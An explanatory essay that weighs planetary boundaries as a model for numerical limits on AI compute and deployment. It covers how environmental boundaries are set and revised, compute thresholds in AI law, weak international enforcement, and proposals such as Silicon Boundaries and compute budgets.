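# Planetary boundaries as a model for limits on the scale of AI, and whether such limits can hold without sanctions

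## What is a planetary boundary, and what would its counterpart for AI be?

Planetary boundaries are numerical limits on the pressure that humanity puts on nine environmental processes, including the climate, the ozone layer and the flow of fresh water. Twenty-nine scientists led by the Swedish researcher Johan Rockström proposed them in 2009. Cities, companies and the European Union have since used the idea, according to *Planetary Boundaries*, an overview from the Stockholm Resilience Centre, which Rockström founded.

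Several authors have suggested limits of the same kind for artificial intelligence, and lawmakers already attach duties to AI models above a certain size. Whether the comparison works depends on what a planetary boundary is, which even specialists have misunderstood each other about.

### The environmental limits

Carbon dioxide is the simplest example. Scientists measure its concentration in the air in parts per million (ppm), and this concentration is the *control variable* for climate change. It was about 280 ppm before industrialisation. *Planetary Boundaries* (Rockström, Steffen and colleagues, 2009) put the *boundary* at 350 ppm. The atmosphere passed that level in 1987, and the latest figure is a record 426 ppm (Thompson, 2026, *9 ‘boundaries’ keep Earth livable. We’ve breached 7 of them*).

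*Tipping points*, which lie somewhere above the boundary, are levels of pressure beyond which part of the Earth system changes abruptly and may not return to its earlier state. Melting polar ice is the usual example. As the ice retreats, it exposes darker water, which absorbs more sunlight, and the extra heat melts more ice. A monsoon could also shift into a new state, according to the shorter version of the proposal, published in *Nature* by Rockström, Steffen, Noone and others. Nobody knows exactly where these points lie, so the scientists use a good deal of judgement to estimate a range in which serious risk begins and to place the boundary at its cautious end.

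A boundary is therefore a line that people draw some way short of a tipping point, which is a property of nature. *The Boundaries of the Planetary Boundary Framework* (Biermann and Kim, 2020) recounts that Rockström's group has blamed much of the criticism of its work on scientists who confuse the two. Katherine Richardson, who led the 2023 update of the framework, compared a breach to high blood pressure, which raises the odds of a heart attack but does not guarantee one. Some of the nine processes have no known global tipping point. For land use, which is one of these, the worry is that many local collapses add up to a global problem.

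The *safe operating space* is the set of conditions in which every boundary holds at once. They have to hold together because Rockström and colleagues worked out each limit on the assumption that humanity was respecting all the others.

The table below gives one control variable for each process. The figures come from *Planetary Health Check 2025*, the annual assessment by PBScience, a laboratory at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) in Germany.

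| Process | Control variable | Boundary | 2025 value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Carbon dioxide in the air | 350 ppm | 423 ppm |
| Biosphere integrity (loss of species and of natural productivity) | Extinctions per million species per year | 10 | 100 to 1,000 |
| Land system change | Share of original forest still standing | at least 75% | 59% |
| Freshwater change | Share of land where people have disturbed streamflow | 12.9% | 22.6% |
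| Biogeochemical flows (nitrogen and phosphorus, mostly from fertiliser) | Nitrogen fixed for farming | 62 million tonnes a year | 165 million tonnes |
| Ocean acidification | Saturation of surface water with aragonite, a mineral that shells are made of | at least 2.86 | 2.84 |
| Atmospheric aerosol loading (fine particles in the air) | Difference in haziness between the hemispheres | 0.10 | 0.063 |
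| Stratospheric ozone depletion | Ozone, in Dobson units | at least 277 | 285.7 |
| Novel entities (synthetic chemicals, plastics) | Share released without adequate safety tests | 0% | above zero |

PIK's *Planetary Health Check* (2026) again finds that seven of the nine planetary boundaries have been breached, all but those for aerosols and ozone. Sangomla (2026) reports in *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends* that four of the seven (climate, biosphere integrity, biogeochemical flows and novel entities) are now in what the scientists call the high-risk zone.

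The choice of control variable can determine whether a process is rated high-risk. Climate has two control variables. The 2025 carbon dioxide level of 423 ppm is below the high-risk line of 450, but the extra energy that human activity traps in the atmosphere, at 2.97 watts per square metre, is about twice its high-risk line of 1.5. Anyone hoping to set a limit for AI must also choose what to measure, with much less science to draw on.

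Planetary boundaries are not legally binding. The world had passed the carbon dioxide limit more than twenty years before scientists published it, so from the start the limit described an existing problem. Such a number becomes an obligation only through a separate political decision. Biermann and Kim give the example of the 2°C warming figure, which a German advisory council named as a "guard rail" in the 1990s and governments formally accepted in the Paris Agreement of 2015.

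### What there is to measure in AI

The AI systems discussed here are general-purpose: they can, for example, hold conversations, write software and do office work. Each is built around a *model*, a very large network of adjustable numbers. Developers *train* the model by feeding it large amounts of text, images and other data and adjusting the numbers when it makes mistakes. The first stage of training requires the most computing and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). People then *run* the trained model, which calculates a reply to each request they send. Engineers call this inference. *Deployment* means putting the system into real use, either with the public or inside the company that built it.

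Both training and running use *compute*. The word can refer to chips and data centres, but in law and policy it usually means the amount of calculation, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each operation is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication, on numbers stored in a kind of scientific notation. FLOP is a total, like the kilometres of a journey, while FLOP per second is a speed. Specialists confuse the two as well. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), for example, gives operations per second as the usual unit for compute thresholds, although the thresholds it lists are totals.

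A simple formula gives the approximate cost of running a model. *Iris Content Guard* (2026), a paper on automated review of conversations, puts the main term at

2 × (active parameters) × (tokens processed).

A model's parameters are its adjustable numbers, and the "active" ones are those used in a given calculation. Tokens are the word fragments a model processes and produces. Training takes roughly three times as much computation per token as running the model, because the calculation also runs backwards through the network to correct its parameters.

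Training a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while a single exchange of 1,000 tokens takes only 2 × 10¹⁴. But if a billion people each have ten such exchanges a day, running the model uses as much computation every four and a half days as its entire training did. This is why *The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point* (2026) describes the computing load of inference as potentially far larger than that of training, even though a handful of chips can answer any one query.

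FLOP also has a weakness as a unit, because operations can use numbers of different lengths. The traditional format stores each number in 32 bits, but *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) explains that modern chips can also work with 16, 8 or even 4. Shorter numbers need fewer transistors, so two companies could report the same FLOP but have used quite different amounts of hardware and electricity.

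The most direct measure of AI's *deployment scale*, or how much AI is in use, is running compute. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a model of competition between states, treats it as just as important as training compute, on the grounds that training creates a capability and only running the model delivers it. Deployment can also be measured by the number of users. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that at least 700 million people were using leading systems every week, and by September OpenAI alone reported 1.2 billion. However, user counts do not show how much each person uses AI. One person may ask for a recipe while another sets hundreds of *agents* to work. Agents are AI systems that pursue a goal with tools such as a web browser and with little human oversight. They are also hard to count, because one agent can hand parts of its task to others. Electricity is easy to meter, but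 a data centre's meter does not separate AI from other computing.

Like the original, an AI counterpart of a planetary boundary would need a measurable quantity, a level at which serious danger begins, and a line on the safe side of that level. The quantity could be compute or the scale of deployment. The closest thing to a tipping point is what Bengio and colleagues call loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". It is much harder to determine whether any amount of compute or number of agents marks the onset of loss of control.

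Planetary boundaries and today's AI laws also differ in scale. The 350 ppm limit applies to carbon dioxide in the whole atmosphere, whoever emitted it. The thresholds in AI laws apply to one model at a time, so a hundred models just under the threshold would all comply. These thresholds also cover only training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the European, American and British regimes and found that none of them attaches a duty to running a model. A closer match for a planetary boundary would be a limit on a world total, such as all the compute that runs AI. Someone would then have to divide that total among countries and companies before any of them knew how much it could use.

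### Triggers, caps and capability thresholds

In the 2009 paper, "threshold" means a tipping point in nature, but in AI policy it usually means a number in a rule. Rules use these numbers in different ways.

A *trigger threshold* is a number above which extra duties apply. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. Its developer must then test it, report serious incidents and protect it against theft, but may keep training and selling it. A *cap* is a number that nobody may exceed. Road law has both. A lorry above a certain weight needs a driver with a special licence, and no lorry may cross a bridge if it exceeds the bridge's weight limit.

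A *capability threshold* is defined by what a model can do, such as give useful instructions for acquiring a biological weapon, rather than by what went into making it. It can serve as a trigger, if crossing it obliges a company to add safeguards, or as a cap, if no one may build a model that crosses it.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends using training compute only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, because compute is easy to count and forecast but a poor proxy for danger. Capabilities are closer to the harm and should be the main trigger for safety measures. A limit on risk itself would be best in principle. Under American aviation rules, for example, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Nobody can yet estimate AI risks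 that reliably.

Koessler and colleagues explicitly reject compute as the basis for deciding whether a risky activity may go ahead, which is how a compute cap would use it. The best reply in defense of a cap is that a company can calculate the compute of a training run before it starts, but can test a model's capabilities only once the model exists.

Like a cap, a planetary boundary is a single line on a scale with one side marked as safe. It has less legal force than a trigger, because crossing it creates no duty.

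### Who can punish a breach

Once a limit becomes a rule, compliance, verification and sanctions need to be distinguished. *Compliance* is behaviour that keeps to the rule, whatever the motive; a country that could never afford a giant training run complies with a cap on such runs without trying. *Verification* is how outsiders check compliance. A *sanction* is a penalty that others impose for a breach, such as a fine, a trade restriction or the loss of rights under a treaty. Sanctions can continue after a means of verification is lost. The United Nations has had sanctions on North Korea since 2006 over its nuclear tests, and they stayed in force after a Russian veto in 2024 ended the mandate of the expert panel that monitored them.

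Only the UN Security Council can order nearly every state to impose penalties on another. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, it must first find a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then require all UN members to cut trade, finance or communications with the offender, and it can authorise force. But any of its five permanent members, which include the United States and China, can veto such a decision. The leading AI companies are American and Chinese, so the Council could hardly punish the two states that an AI limit would concern most.

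The World Trade Organization (WTO), by contrast, leaves penalties to its members. If a government loses a dispute and fails to comply with the ruling, the WTO can authorise the government that complained to retaliate, usually with tariffs, up to the value of the harm. In 2019 it allowed the United States to retaliate against about $7.5 billion a year of European trade over subsidies to the aircraft maker Airbus. The WTO can authorise retaliation only for breaches of its agreements, and exceeding an AI limit would not in itself be a breach.

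Most other treaty bodies have weaker powers or none, because states write the treaties and few will sign up to a body that can punish them. A state that dislikes a treaty can usually stay out or leave. The Paris Agreement requires its compliance committee to be "non-adversarial and non-punitive". The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, can withdraw its technical help from an offender, but for anything harsher it has to report the case to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto action. Some environmental treaties allow members to suspend an offender's rights, but this is unusual.

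Scientific panels are even further from enforcing limits. The *International AI Safety Report* was guided by experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, and it makes no specific policy recommendations. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change assesses evidence and leaves the decisions to governments. If such a panel calculated a boundary for AI, it could only publish the number.

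Individual governments have more power to enforce a limit, since they can fine companies that operate on their territory, refuse to export chips or put tariffs on a rival's goods. These measures work best against companies and small states. They also depend on the government wanting the limit kept, which it may not if its own companies are in the lead.

Can science set a limit for AI, as it has at least tried to do for carbon dioxide and ozone? If so, would states and companies keep to that limit when nobody could punish them for breaking it?

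## How do scientists set a planetary boundary, and how much of it is judgement?

Scientists set a planetary boundary in four steps. They choose a process that helps keep the Earth stable, pick a measurable quantity to stand for it, estimate the range over which risk rises, and put the limit at the cautious end of that range. Each step involves choices that scientists cannot settle with data. In 2009 Rockström and colleagues called their numbers "rough, first estimates only".

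### The method

Scientists base their picture of a healthy planet on the Holocene, the roughly 11,700 years since the last ice age, during which people took up farming and built the first cities. The average surface temperature stayed within about half a degree of 14°C throughout. *Planetary Boundaries guide humanity's future on Earth* (Rockström, Donges and colleagues, 2024) uses this period as the reference because no other geological epoch is known for certain to be able to support civilisation. The scientists want to keep the planet in a similar state, without trying to turn it back into wilderness.

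Scientists also have to choose which processes to set boundaries for. The nine they use are meant to cover everything that regulates the planet as a whole. Two of them, climate and the living world, count as "core" because they have controlled the state of the Earth through geological time. Other researchers have asked for more boundaries, such as for ocean circulation and soil degradation. The 2024 review rejected these on the grounds that the existing nine already capture the processes involved.

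Scientists then choose a control variable for each process. Carbon dioxide is convenient because an observatory on Mauna Loa in Hawaii has measured it since the late 1950s. Nobody can measure the worldwide disturbance of streamflow directly, so scientists estimate it with computer models. The variables also describe different stages between cause and harm. Nitrogen fixed for farming is a cause, and the thickness of the ozone layer is a condition of the environment. Extinctions are damage already done, so a limit on them gives a late warning.

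Scientists use many kinds of evidence to estimate where risk begins to rise. PBScience lists the big international assessments of climate and biodiversity, departures from Holocene conditions, computer simulations, studies of how well ecosystems recover from shocks, and known feedbacks and tipping points. Experts weigh this evidence and settle on a range, since no formula turns it into a number. The cautious end of the range becomes the boundary and the far end becomes the *high-risk line*, with a "zone of increasing risk" in between.

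PBScience says it is "not yet possible to give a precise description" of how fast the risk increases inside that zone. A planetary boundary therefore has no probability attached, unlike the aviation rule, which limits catastrophic failures to one in a billion flight-hours.

The method does not work for synthetic chemicals and plastics because they did not exist in the Holocene, so there is no natural level to compare them with. The same is true of AI. For chemicals, the scientists instead set the limit at zero for those released without adequate safety tests. This is in effect a rule about testing, and it does not estimate how much plastic the planet can take.

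### The climate boundary

The *Nature* version of the 2009 proposal gave three reasons for limiting carbon dioxide to 350 ppm. The first was that climate models of the time probably understated long-term warming. Most projected that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually cause about 3°C of warming, but they left out slow feedbacks such as shrinking ice sheets and shifting vegetation. Including these feedbacks raised the estimate to about 6°C.

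The second reason supplied the actual number. Geological records suggest that the planet was largely free of ice until carbon dioxide fell below about 450 ppm, give or take 100. The threshold for keeping large polar ice sheets might therefore lie anywhere between 350 and 550 ppm. Taking the cautious end of the range gives

450 − 100 = 350 ppm.

The third reason was that parts of the Earth were already changing at the carbon dioxide level of the time, 387 ppm. Arctic summer sea ice was retreating, Greenland and West Antarctica were losing ice, and sea level was rising faster.

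The evidence supports the range, but choosing the bottom of it is a decision about how much risk to accept. If the group had used the central estimate of 450 ppm, the world would still be within the carbon dioxide limit at today's 426 ppm.

The second climate limit is on *radiative forcing*, the extra energy trapped in the atmosphere, measured in watts per square metre. It includes the effect of methane and other greenhouse gases as well as carbon dioxide, minus the cooling effect of haze. The boundary is 1 watt above the pre-industrial level, and the high-risk line is 1.5. According to Globaïa's *A Living Planet* (2026), an interactive companion to the Planetary Health Check, forcing has reached 3.1 watts.

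These two climate limits do not fit together well. A standard approximation gives the forcing from carbon dioxide alone, where C is the concentration in ppm:

forcing ≈ 5.35 × ln(C ÷ 280)

Carbon dioxide at 350 ppm produces a forcing of about 1.2 watts per square metre, slightly over the forcing boundary. The high-risk lines are much further apart. The line for forcing is 1.5 watts, which corresponds to about 371 ppm of carbon dioxide, but the line for carbon dioxide is 450 ppm, which would produce 2.5 watts on its own. The two lines could mark the same danger only if the cooling from haze exceeded the warming from other greenhouse gases by 1 watt. Because the high-risk lines differ, carbon dioxide can be below its line while total forcing is at twice the high-risk level.

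In 2015 the scientists lowered the high-risk line for carbon dioxide from 550 ppm to 450 ppm because newer research had found greater danger at lower concentrations. They kept the boundary at 350 ppm.

### Ozone and extinctions

Ozone high in the atmosphere protects life from ultraviolet radiation. Its loss over Antarctica is about as clear a threshold as any in environmental science. Industrial chemicals containing chlorine had accumulated in the air for decades. In the extreme cold of the polar winter, reactions on cloud particles turn these chemicals into forms that destroy ozone within weeks once sunlight returns in spring. Scientists discovered the resulting ozone hole in the 1980s.

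The ozone boundary limits how far the average amount of ozone over the whole planet can fall. Outside the polar regions, ozone thins gradually, with no known point of collapse. The 2009 group put the limit at 275.5 Dobson units and the high-risk line at 261, exactly 5% and 10% below the pre-industrial level of 290. Scientists understand the chemistry in detail, but 5% is a round number that people chose. PBScience has since adjusted the two figures slightly, to 277 and 263.

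A global average can also hide severe regional damage. In 2009 average ozone was 283 Dobson units, which was within the limit, even though a hole still opened over Antarctica every spring. A treaty has since removed most of the cause, and the 2026 reading is 286.

The case for the biodiversity boundary is much weaker. The natural rate of extinction is about one species per million per year, the boundary is 10, and the high-risk line is 100. For the roughly two million species that biologists have named, the boundary would allow about twenty extinctions a year. Nobody has identified a change in the planet that begins at twenty rather than at ten or forty. *Ecology, ethology, and evolution in the Anthropocene* notes a long-running dispute over whether the idea of a tipping point applies to global biodiversity at all. In *Nature*, the 2009 group admitted that extinction was a weak indicator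 and that its limit was very preliminary.

Counting extinctions also misses what living things do for the planet, such as taking up carbon. In 2015 the scientists added a stopgap index of how intact ecosystems are. It relied on experts' guesses about how abundant species used to be, which nobody can make for much of the ocean. In 2023 they replaced it with the share of natural plant growth that people use up or prevent. The limit is 10% and the high-risk line is 20%. PBScience put the actual share at 30% in 2025, while Globaïa gives 21% for 2026.

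### Revisions since 2009

The number of breached boundaries rose from three in 2009 to four in 2015, six in 2023 and seven in 2025, and did not change in 2026. The original three were climate, biodiversity and the nitrogen cycle. The table shows how the other four were added, using figures from the 2024 review by Rockström and colleagues and from PBScience.

| Process | Earlier limit and reading | New limit and reading | Year of change |
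|---|---|---|---|
| Land use | Cropland: at most 15% of land (reading 11.7%) | Forest: at least 75% of original cover (reading 62%) | 2015 |
| Fresh water | Consumption: at most 4,000 km³ a year (reading 2,600) | Land with disturbed streamflow: at most 10.2% (reading 18.2%) | 2023 |
| Novel entities | No numerical limit | Untested synthetic chemicals: 0% (reading above zero) | 2023 |
| Ocean acidification | Aragonite saturation: at least 2.752 (reading 2.8) | Aragonite saturation: at least 2.86 (reading 2.84) | 2025 |

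Each of these boundaries entered the list in the same revision that changed how it was measured, changed where it was set, or gave it a number for the first time.

Ocean acidification is the most marginal case. Sea water becomes more acidic as it absorbs carbon dioxide, and it then holds less of the dissolved material that corals and shellfish use to build their skeletons and shells. The limit has always been 80% of the pre-industrial saturation with aragonite, a mineral they build from. In 2025 PBScience raised its estimate of the pre-industrial level from 3.44 to 3.57, which raised the limit from 2.75 to 2.86. The 2025 reading of 2.84 falls short of the new limit but would have counted as safe under the old one. The high-risk threshold is now 2.75, the same as the old limit to two decimal places.

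The scientists had good reasons for most of these changes. Cropland area is a poor guide to how land affects the climate, while forests store carbon and recycle rain. Total water consumption left out the soil moisture that plants depend on. According to Biermann and Kim, outside critics had argued years earlier that humanity had already crossed the freshwater boundary. At least one revision made the picture look better. When the group changed its measure of nitrogen in 2015, the limit rose from 35 million tonnes a year to 62 million, and the overshoot shrank from about 3.5 times the limit to 2.4 times.

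The number of boundaries crossed is a poor measure of how quickly the planet is deteriorating. It went up by one because of a recalculation of pre-industrial ocean conditions. The 39 ppm rise in carbon dioxide between the 2009 proposal and the 2026 Health Check added nothing, because the climate boundary was already counted as crossed in 2009.

Globaïa's *Planetary Health Check 2026* (2026) has 14 control variables, one more than the 2025 edition. The new variable appears to be haze over South Asia, which the global aerosol measure misses because it only compares the two hemispheres.

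### Objections and replies

Some of the harshest criticism came from the ecologists José Montoya, Ian Donohue and Stuart Pimm, who wrote in 2018 that planetary boundaries for biodiversity "have no evidence to support them" and "promote pernicious policies" (quoted in Biermann and Kim). Other Earth-system scientists made a milder version of the same point about land and fresh water, asking why a boundary should be set at one number rather than another if there is no global threshold.

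Rockström and his co-authors dismissed the criticism by Montoya's group as "ill-informed and misguided", and said it was another case of confusing boundaries with tipping points. A boundary can be useful without a tipping point behind it, but their reply does not explain why the limit on extinctions should be 10 instead of 5 or 50.

The framework's proponents have a better reply, which is that regional collapses can have global effects. According to the 2024 review by Rockström and colleagues, deforestation, species loss and warming together put large parts of the Amazon at risk of an irreversible shift to sparse tree cover, which would make the forest less able to help regulate the planet. This is a fair defence of a boundary for forests, but it supports a boundary for extinctions less well. Biermann and Kim also point out that nobody knows whether regional tipping points can add up to a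 global one.

Another worry is that people will treat a limit as permission to do damage up to that point. An editorial in *Nature*, printed with the original paper, warned that policymakers might use boundaries to justify environmental damage "up to the point of no return". William Schlesinger, an American biogeochemist, likewise argued in a commentary at the time that waiting until the limit is near lets people keep their bad habits until it is too late to change them.

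The phosphorus boundary proved the critics right on this point. In 2009 the group limited the flow of phosphorus into the sea to 11 million tonnes a year, to stop large parts of the ocean from losing their oxygen. The actual flow was 8.5 million tonnes, so phosphorus counted as safe. But phosphorus from fertiliser passes through rivers and lakes first, and it can cause harmful algal growth there long before the ocean is in danger. The 2015 update added a limit of 6.2 million tonnes a year on the phosphorus that reaches farm soils in fertiliser, when the world was already using 14 million.

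PBScience responds to the worry that boundaries invite pollution up to the line by presenting them as an addition to local pollution rules and species protection, which should stay in force whatever the global measurements show. That is sensible, though it depends on governments interpreting the boundaries the same way. For now the danger is mostly theoretical, since the world has already crossed seven of the nine boundaries.

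The most important objection for other uses of the idea is that acceptable risk is a political question. The 2009 paper conceded that choosing a safe distance involves "normative judgments of how societies choose to deal with risk ...". Yet the group did not systematically seek the views of governments or civil society, and almost all of its 29 members were natural scientists. Biermann and Kim conclude that the admission did not change how the experts worked.

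The scientists reply by separating the boundary from the response to it. The 2015 update stated that the framework "does not dictate how societies should develop" and left those decisions to politics. The 2024 review goes further and describes the boundaries as set purely on biophysical grounds, with no allowance for human needs or feasibility. The evidence is purely biophysical, but the decision to set a boundary at the cautious end of the range also depends on a preference for caution, which is a value judgement even if most people share it.

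A planetary boundary can depend on the question scientists are asked. In a later project, *Safe and just Earth system boundaries*, Rockström, Gupta and colleagues (2023) set some limits to keep the planet stable and others to protect people from significant harm. For climate, the stable-planet limit was 1.5°C of warming and the limit based on harm was 1°C, because vulnerable communities were already suffering below 1.5°C. Protecting people also led to stricter limits on nitrogen and aerosols. The two limits were the same for fresh water, phosphorus and the living world, so the value judgement changed the number in half of the cases.

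### Who has to cut

A global limit also leaves open who must cut back. Dividing the 62 million tonnes of nitrogen equally would give each person about 7.5 kilograms a year, compared with an average of 20 today. But equal shares would suit fertiliser poorly, because some farmers work exhausted soils and need more, while others use so much that it washes into rivers. Shares based on present use would reward the heaviest users. For carbon dioxide, past emissions matter too, since rich countries have already used up much of the room below the limit.

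Rockström and colleagues accept that every boundary implies a finite budget and that dividing it raises questions of justice. They point to work that builds on the framework, such as "doughnut economics", which treats the boundaries as a ceiling and adds a floor of basic needs like food and education. A related project compares more than 150 countries on both. These approaches show the trade-offs but do not bind anyone to a share. The 2024 review acknowledges that governing the boundaries would mean moving some sovereignty from states to a collective body, which few states are keen to do.

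In a 2020 article on "democratising" planetary boundaries, Jonathan Pickering and Åsa Persson, a co-author of the 2009 paper, suggested that experts, citizens and policymakers should deliberate together about which risks are acceptable when setting the limits. Experts would still estimate what is likely to happen at each level of pressure, but would no longer decide alone how cautious to be.

The drawback is that the public, or the governments that speak for it, may prefer a comfortable number. Voting for 450 ppm would not make the ice sheets any less vulnerable. It would therefore help to publish the whole range with the estimated risks, and to call the experts' cautious figure the "boundary" and the figure governments agree on the "target", so that people can see how far apart the two are. For most of the nine processes, however, nobody can yet say what the risk is at each level.

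### What "fixed" means here

Planetary boundaries are not negotiable. No country can get the 350 ppm figure raised by complaining about the cost, and the steady growth of emissions since 2009 has not changed it. Scientists do revise the boundaries when they find better evidence or a better measure, and have done so for most of the nine.

However, a limit can remain unchanged without being well founded. The carbon dioxide boundary has stayed the same since 2009, and a geological record supports it. The limit of 10 extinctions per million species has lasted just as long because nobody has come up with a better one, even though the group that proposed it called it very preliminary. Anyone who proposes a fixed number for AI will have to show whether evidence supports it, as with the carbon dioxide boundary, or whether it is provisional, like the extinction limit.

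## Who has proposed boundaries of this kind for AI, and what do they say?

Several groups have applied the idea of planetary boundaries to AI since 2025, but none has so far given a figure for how much AI is too much. Most of the people involved come from sustainable finance or ecological economics. They have worked largely apart from AI safety, where researchers have proposed caps on training compute.

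Some proposals concern AI's effects on society and use the Earth system as an analogy. Others concern the electricity and water that data centres use and the carbon dioxide emissions they cause. The real planetary boundaries already apply to data centres, but they give little guidance on how large AI may grow.

### A safe operating space for society

Of the proposals for AI, Silicon Boundaries follows the planetary boundaries model most closely. It is a joint project of the Oxford Sustainable Finance Group and the research organisation Theia Finance Labs. Its directors, Jakob Thomä and Ben Caldecott, have spent their careers studying what environmental limits mean for investors. They developed the concept in September 2025 and published a first report in March 2026.

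Thomä and Caldecott, in *Understanding, anticipating, and managing the societal instability*, define Silicon Boundaries as the thresholds at which AI and related technologies, including social media, robots and quantum computers, add more to social instability than they bring in benefits. They argue that societies, like ecosystems, need certain conditions to function, such as working institutions and trust between people. Too much AI, or the wrong use of it, could wear these conditions away, and past some point the damage might be abrupt and permanent.

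The March report listed more than thirty boundaries in nine categories. The project's current web page, Oxford Sustainable Finance Group's *Silicon Boundaries*, lists 45 in the same categories. The examples below come from the March report.

| Category | Examples of concerns |
|---|---|
| Information integrity and shared reality | Disinformation; AI agents posing as people |
| Social cohesion and connectedness | Loneliness; polarisation |
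| Political stability | Automated propaganda; information operations outside human control |
| Economic participation and distribution | Job losses; markets that a few firms dominate |
| Physical and mental health | Compulsive use; errors by medical AI |
| Safety, security and the state's monopoly on violence | Autonomous weapons; more AI agents than institutions can monitor |
| Financial stability | Overinvestment in computing; trading algorithms that all move together |
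| Rights, consent and human dignity | Mass surveillance; systems that nobody can switch off |
| Environmental sustainability | Energy and water use; electronic waste |

Loss of control, AI's closest equivalent to a tipping point, has no category of its own, and parts of it appear under politics, security and rights.

None of the 45 boundaries has a published threshold. The March report described the thresholds as "under preparation", and the web page says the group is still defining them. One diagram in the report gives carbon a limit of 1.5°C but has question marks in place of limits for screen time, the spread of digital services and computing power. The researchers have given themselves three years. The launch announcement, Oxford Sustainable Finance Group's *AI could push society past points of no return, new research warns* (2026), says their programme includes work on indicators that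 experts will score.

Some of the gaps will be much harder to fill than others. There is no unit or long statistical record for the "loss of shared factual basis for public discourse," as there is for unemployment.

The report's figures describe how severe the harm could be. Loneliness raises the risk of death by 26%, and in a pessimistic scenario AI could raise unemployment rates by 5–10%. These figures don't give the amount of AI at which such harm begins, which a boundary needs. The loneliness figure also doesn't show how much of the loneliness comes from technology.

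Planetary boundaries are cautious by design, but a Silicon Boundary is a break-even point, where the harm from AI has cancelled out its benefits. Suppose that *x* units of AI use bring benefits of 10*x* and do harm of *x*². Benefits and harm are equal at *x* = 10, where society is no better off than it would be with no AI at all. The best level is *x* = 5, where benefits exceed harm by the most. Caldecott described a boundary differently at the launch, as the point at which AI "begins to erode" one of the conditions that society needs. That would put the boundary far earlier, since harm can begin long before it outweighs the benefits. The project will have to choose between these definitions before it can calculate any boundaries.

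The safe space also differs from the original in having a lower limit as well as an upper one. If too little AI is used, people miss out on its benefits and data centres stand idle. The concern about idle data centres reflects the project's intended readers, who are largely investors. Thomä and Caldecott adapt the earlier idea of a "carbon bubble", in which oil, gas and coal companies were overvalued because the world could not burn all their reserves and still limit warming. In their version, which they call the Silicon Bubble, some of the money now going into chips and data centres could be lost in the same way if society restricts AI to protect itself.

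Analysts could calculate the size of the carbon bubble by comparing fossil fuel reserves with a budget of 565 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide for 2011 to 2050. The reserves were several times larger. Nobody has a budget for compute, so nobody can say whether there is a Silicon Bubble or how large it is.

Four scenarios show how the risks to society and to investors might combine. In "Goldilocks", both stay low. In "Luddite", regulation and public hostility hold AI back, which spares society serious harm but loses investors a lot of money. In "Gilded Cage", AI spreads and does serious harm, leaving a two-tier economy in which the technology companies prosper. In "Icarus", the harm also destroys the value of the investments. The scenarios are laid out in a grid taken from the climate scenarios of the NGFS, a network of central banks and financial supervisors.

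### Boundaries that move

Thomä said that the thresholds for AI are not fixed, which he called "the crucial difference from planetary boundaries." With the climate, he said, "the physics does not negotiate." Good regulation, digital literacy, strong institutions and appealing offline activities let a society absorb more AI safely. Weak institutions, or products that deliberately exploit people's weaknesses, lower the boundary. The boundaries therefore differ from one society to another.

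Thomä overstates the contrast a little. His examples of fixed thresholds include 1.5°C and 2°C, which are targets governments chose, although the melting of an ice sheet is not negotiable. But his main point is right, and it is a problem for anyone who wants a single numerical limit. A limit on AI that is sensible in 2026 could, by 2030, be too strict for a country that has prepared well and too loose for one that has not.

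A movable boundary is also easier to dispute. An AI company could claim that running a training course had made society more tolerant of AI, whereas no company could claim this about the atmosphere's tolerance of carbon dioxide. Without an independent measure of resilience, a regulator would struggle to answer the AI company's claim.

Thomä and Caldecott add that the effects of compute depend on what people use it for, far more than those of carbon do. Society might want to limit compute for personal entertainment while expanding it for health care, but a cap on total compute would apply to both uses alike.

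### Budgets for energy and compute

A second group of proposals starts from the "post-growth" view in ecological economics that rich countries should stop treating economic growth as a goal. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that AI built inside an economy devoted to endless growth will pursue growth too, at people's expense. They want developers to aim for enough of several things at once instead of the maximum of one.

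To judge what counts as enough, they use the Doughnut, the economist Kate Raworth's diagram of basic needs and planetary limits, and redraw it for an imagined future with widespread AI. In that future, health, education, access to energy and connectivity improve, while employment, equality and social cohesion get worse. Pressure from land conversion and fertiliser falls, but climate change and water use intensify. The diagram starts from real data for 2022, but the changes are hypothetical, so it illustrates how one might assess AI and is not a forecast.

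The proposal closest to a limit is for caps on resources, including "compute budgets". It goes back to Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI*. They start by explaining why data centres' electricity use grew by only about 6% between 2010 and 2018 while their computing grew by 550%. Each unit of computing needed about 84% less electricity by 2018, and demand was limited because people can only watch so many videos.

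Wiesner and colleagues think AI models that reason step by step have removed this natural limit. Such a model tends to give better answers the longer it computes, so its owner can always find a use for more computing, and any saving from efficient chips goes into that. Economists call this the rebound effect. William Stanley Jevons described it in 1865, when better steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. The remedy is either a cap on the total, perhaps as budgets for institutions or even individuals, or a tax high enough to make wasteful uses unprofitable.

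Wiesner and colleagues expected efficiency gains to slow as hardware approached its physical limits, but efficiency has improved far more than they expected. According to the International Energy Agency's 2026 update, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year. Total use has still risen, as Wiesner and colleagues said it would, and the electricity use of data centres built for AI grew by 50% in 2025. People are using AI more, and they are moving to tasks such as video generation and work done by AI agents, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query.

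Those same figures show that an energy cap and a compute cap are different limits. If a government froze data centres' electricity use at its present level and the energy per task fell tenfold, operators could run ten times as many tasks within the cap. This would contain the strain on the power grid, but the number of AI agents could still multiply. A budget counted in FLOP would limit the amount of computing, but the environmental damage would still depend on the chips and the power stations. Wiesner and colleagues treat compute budgets as one example of a resource cap, which blurs the difference.

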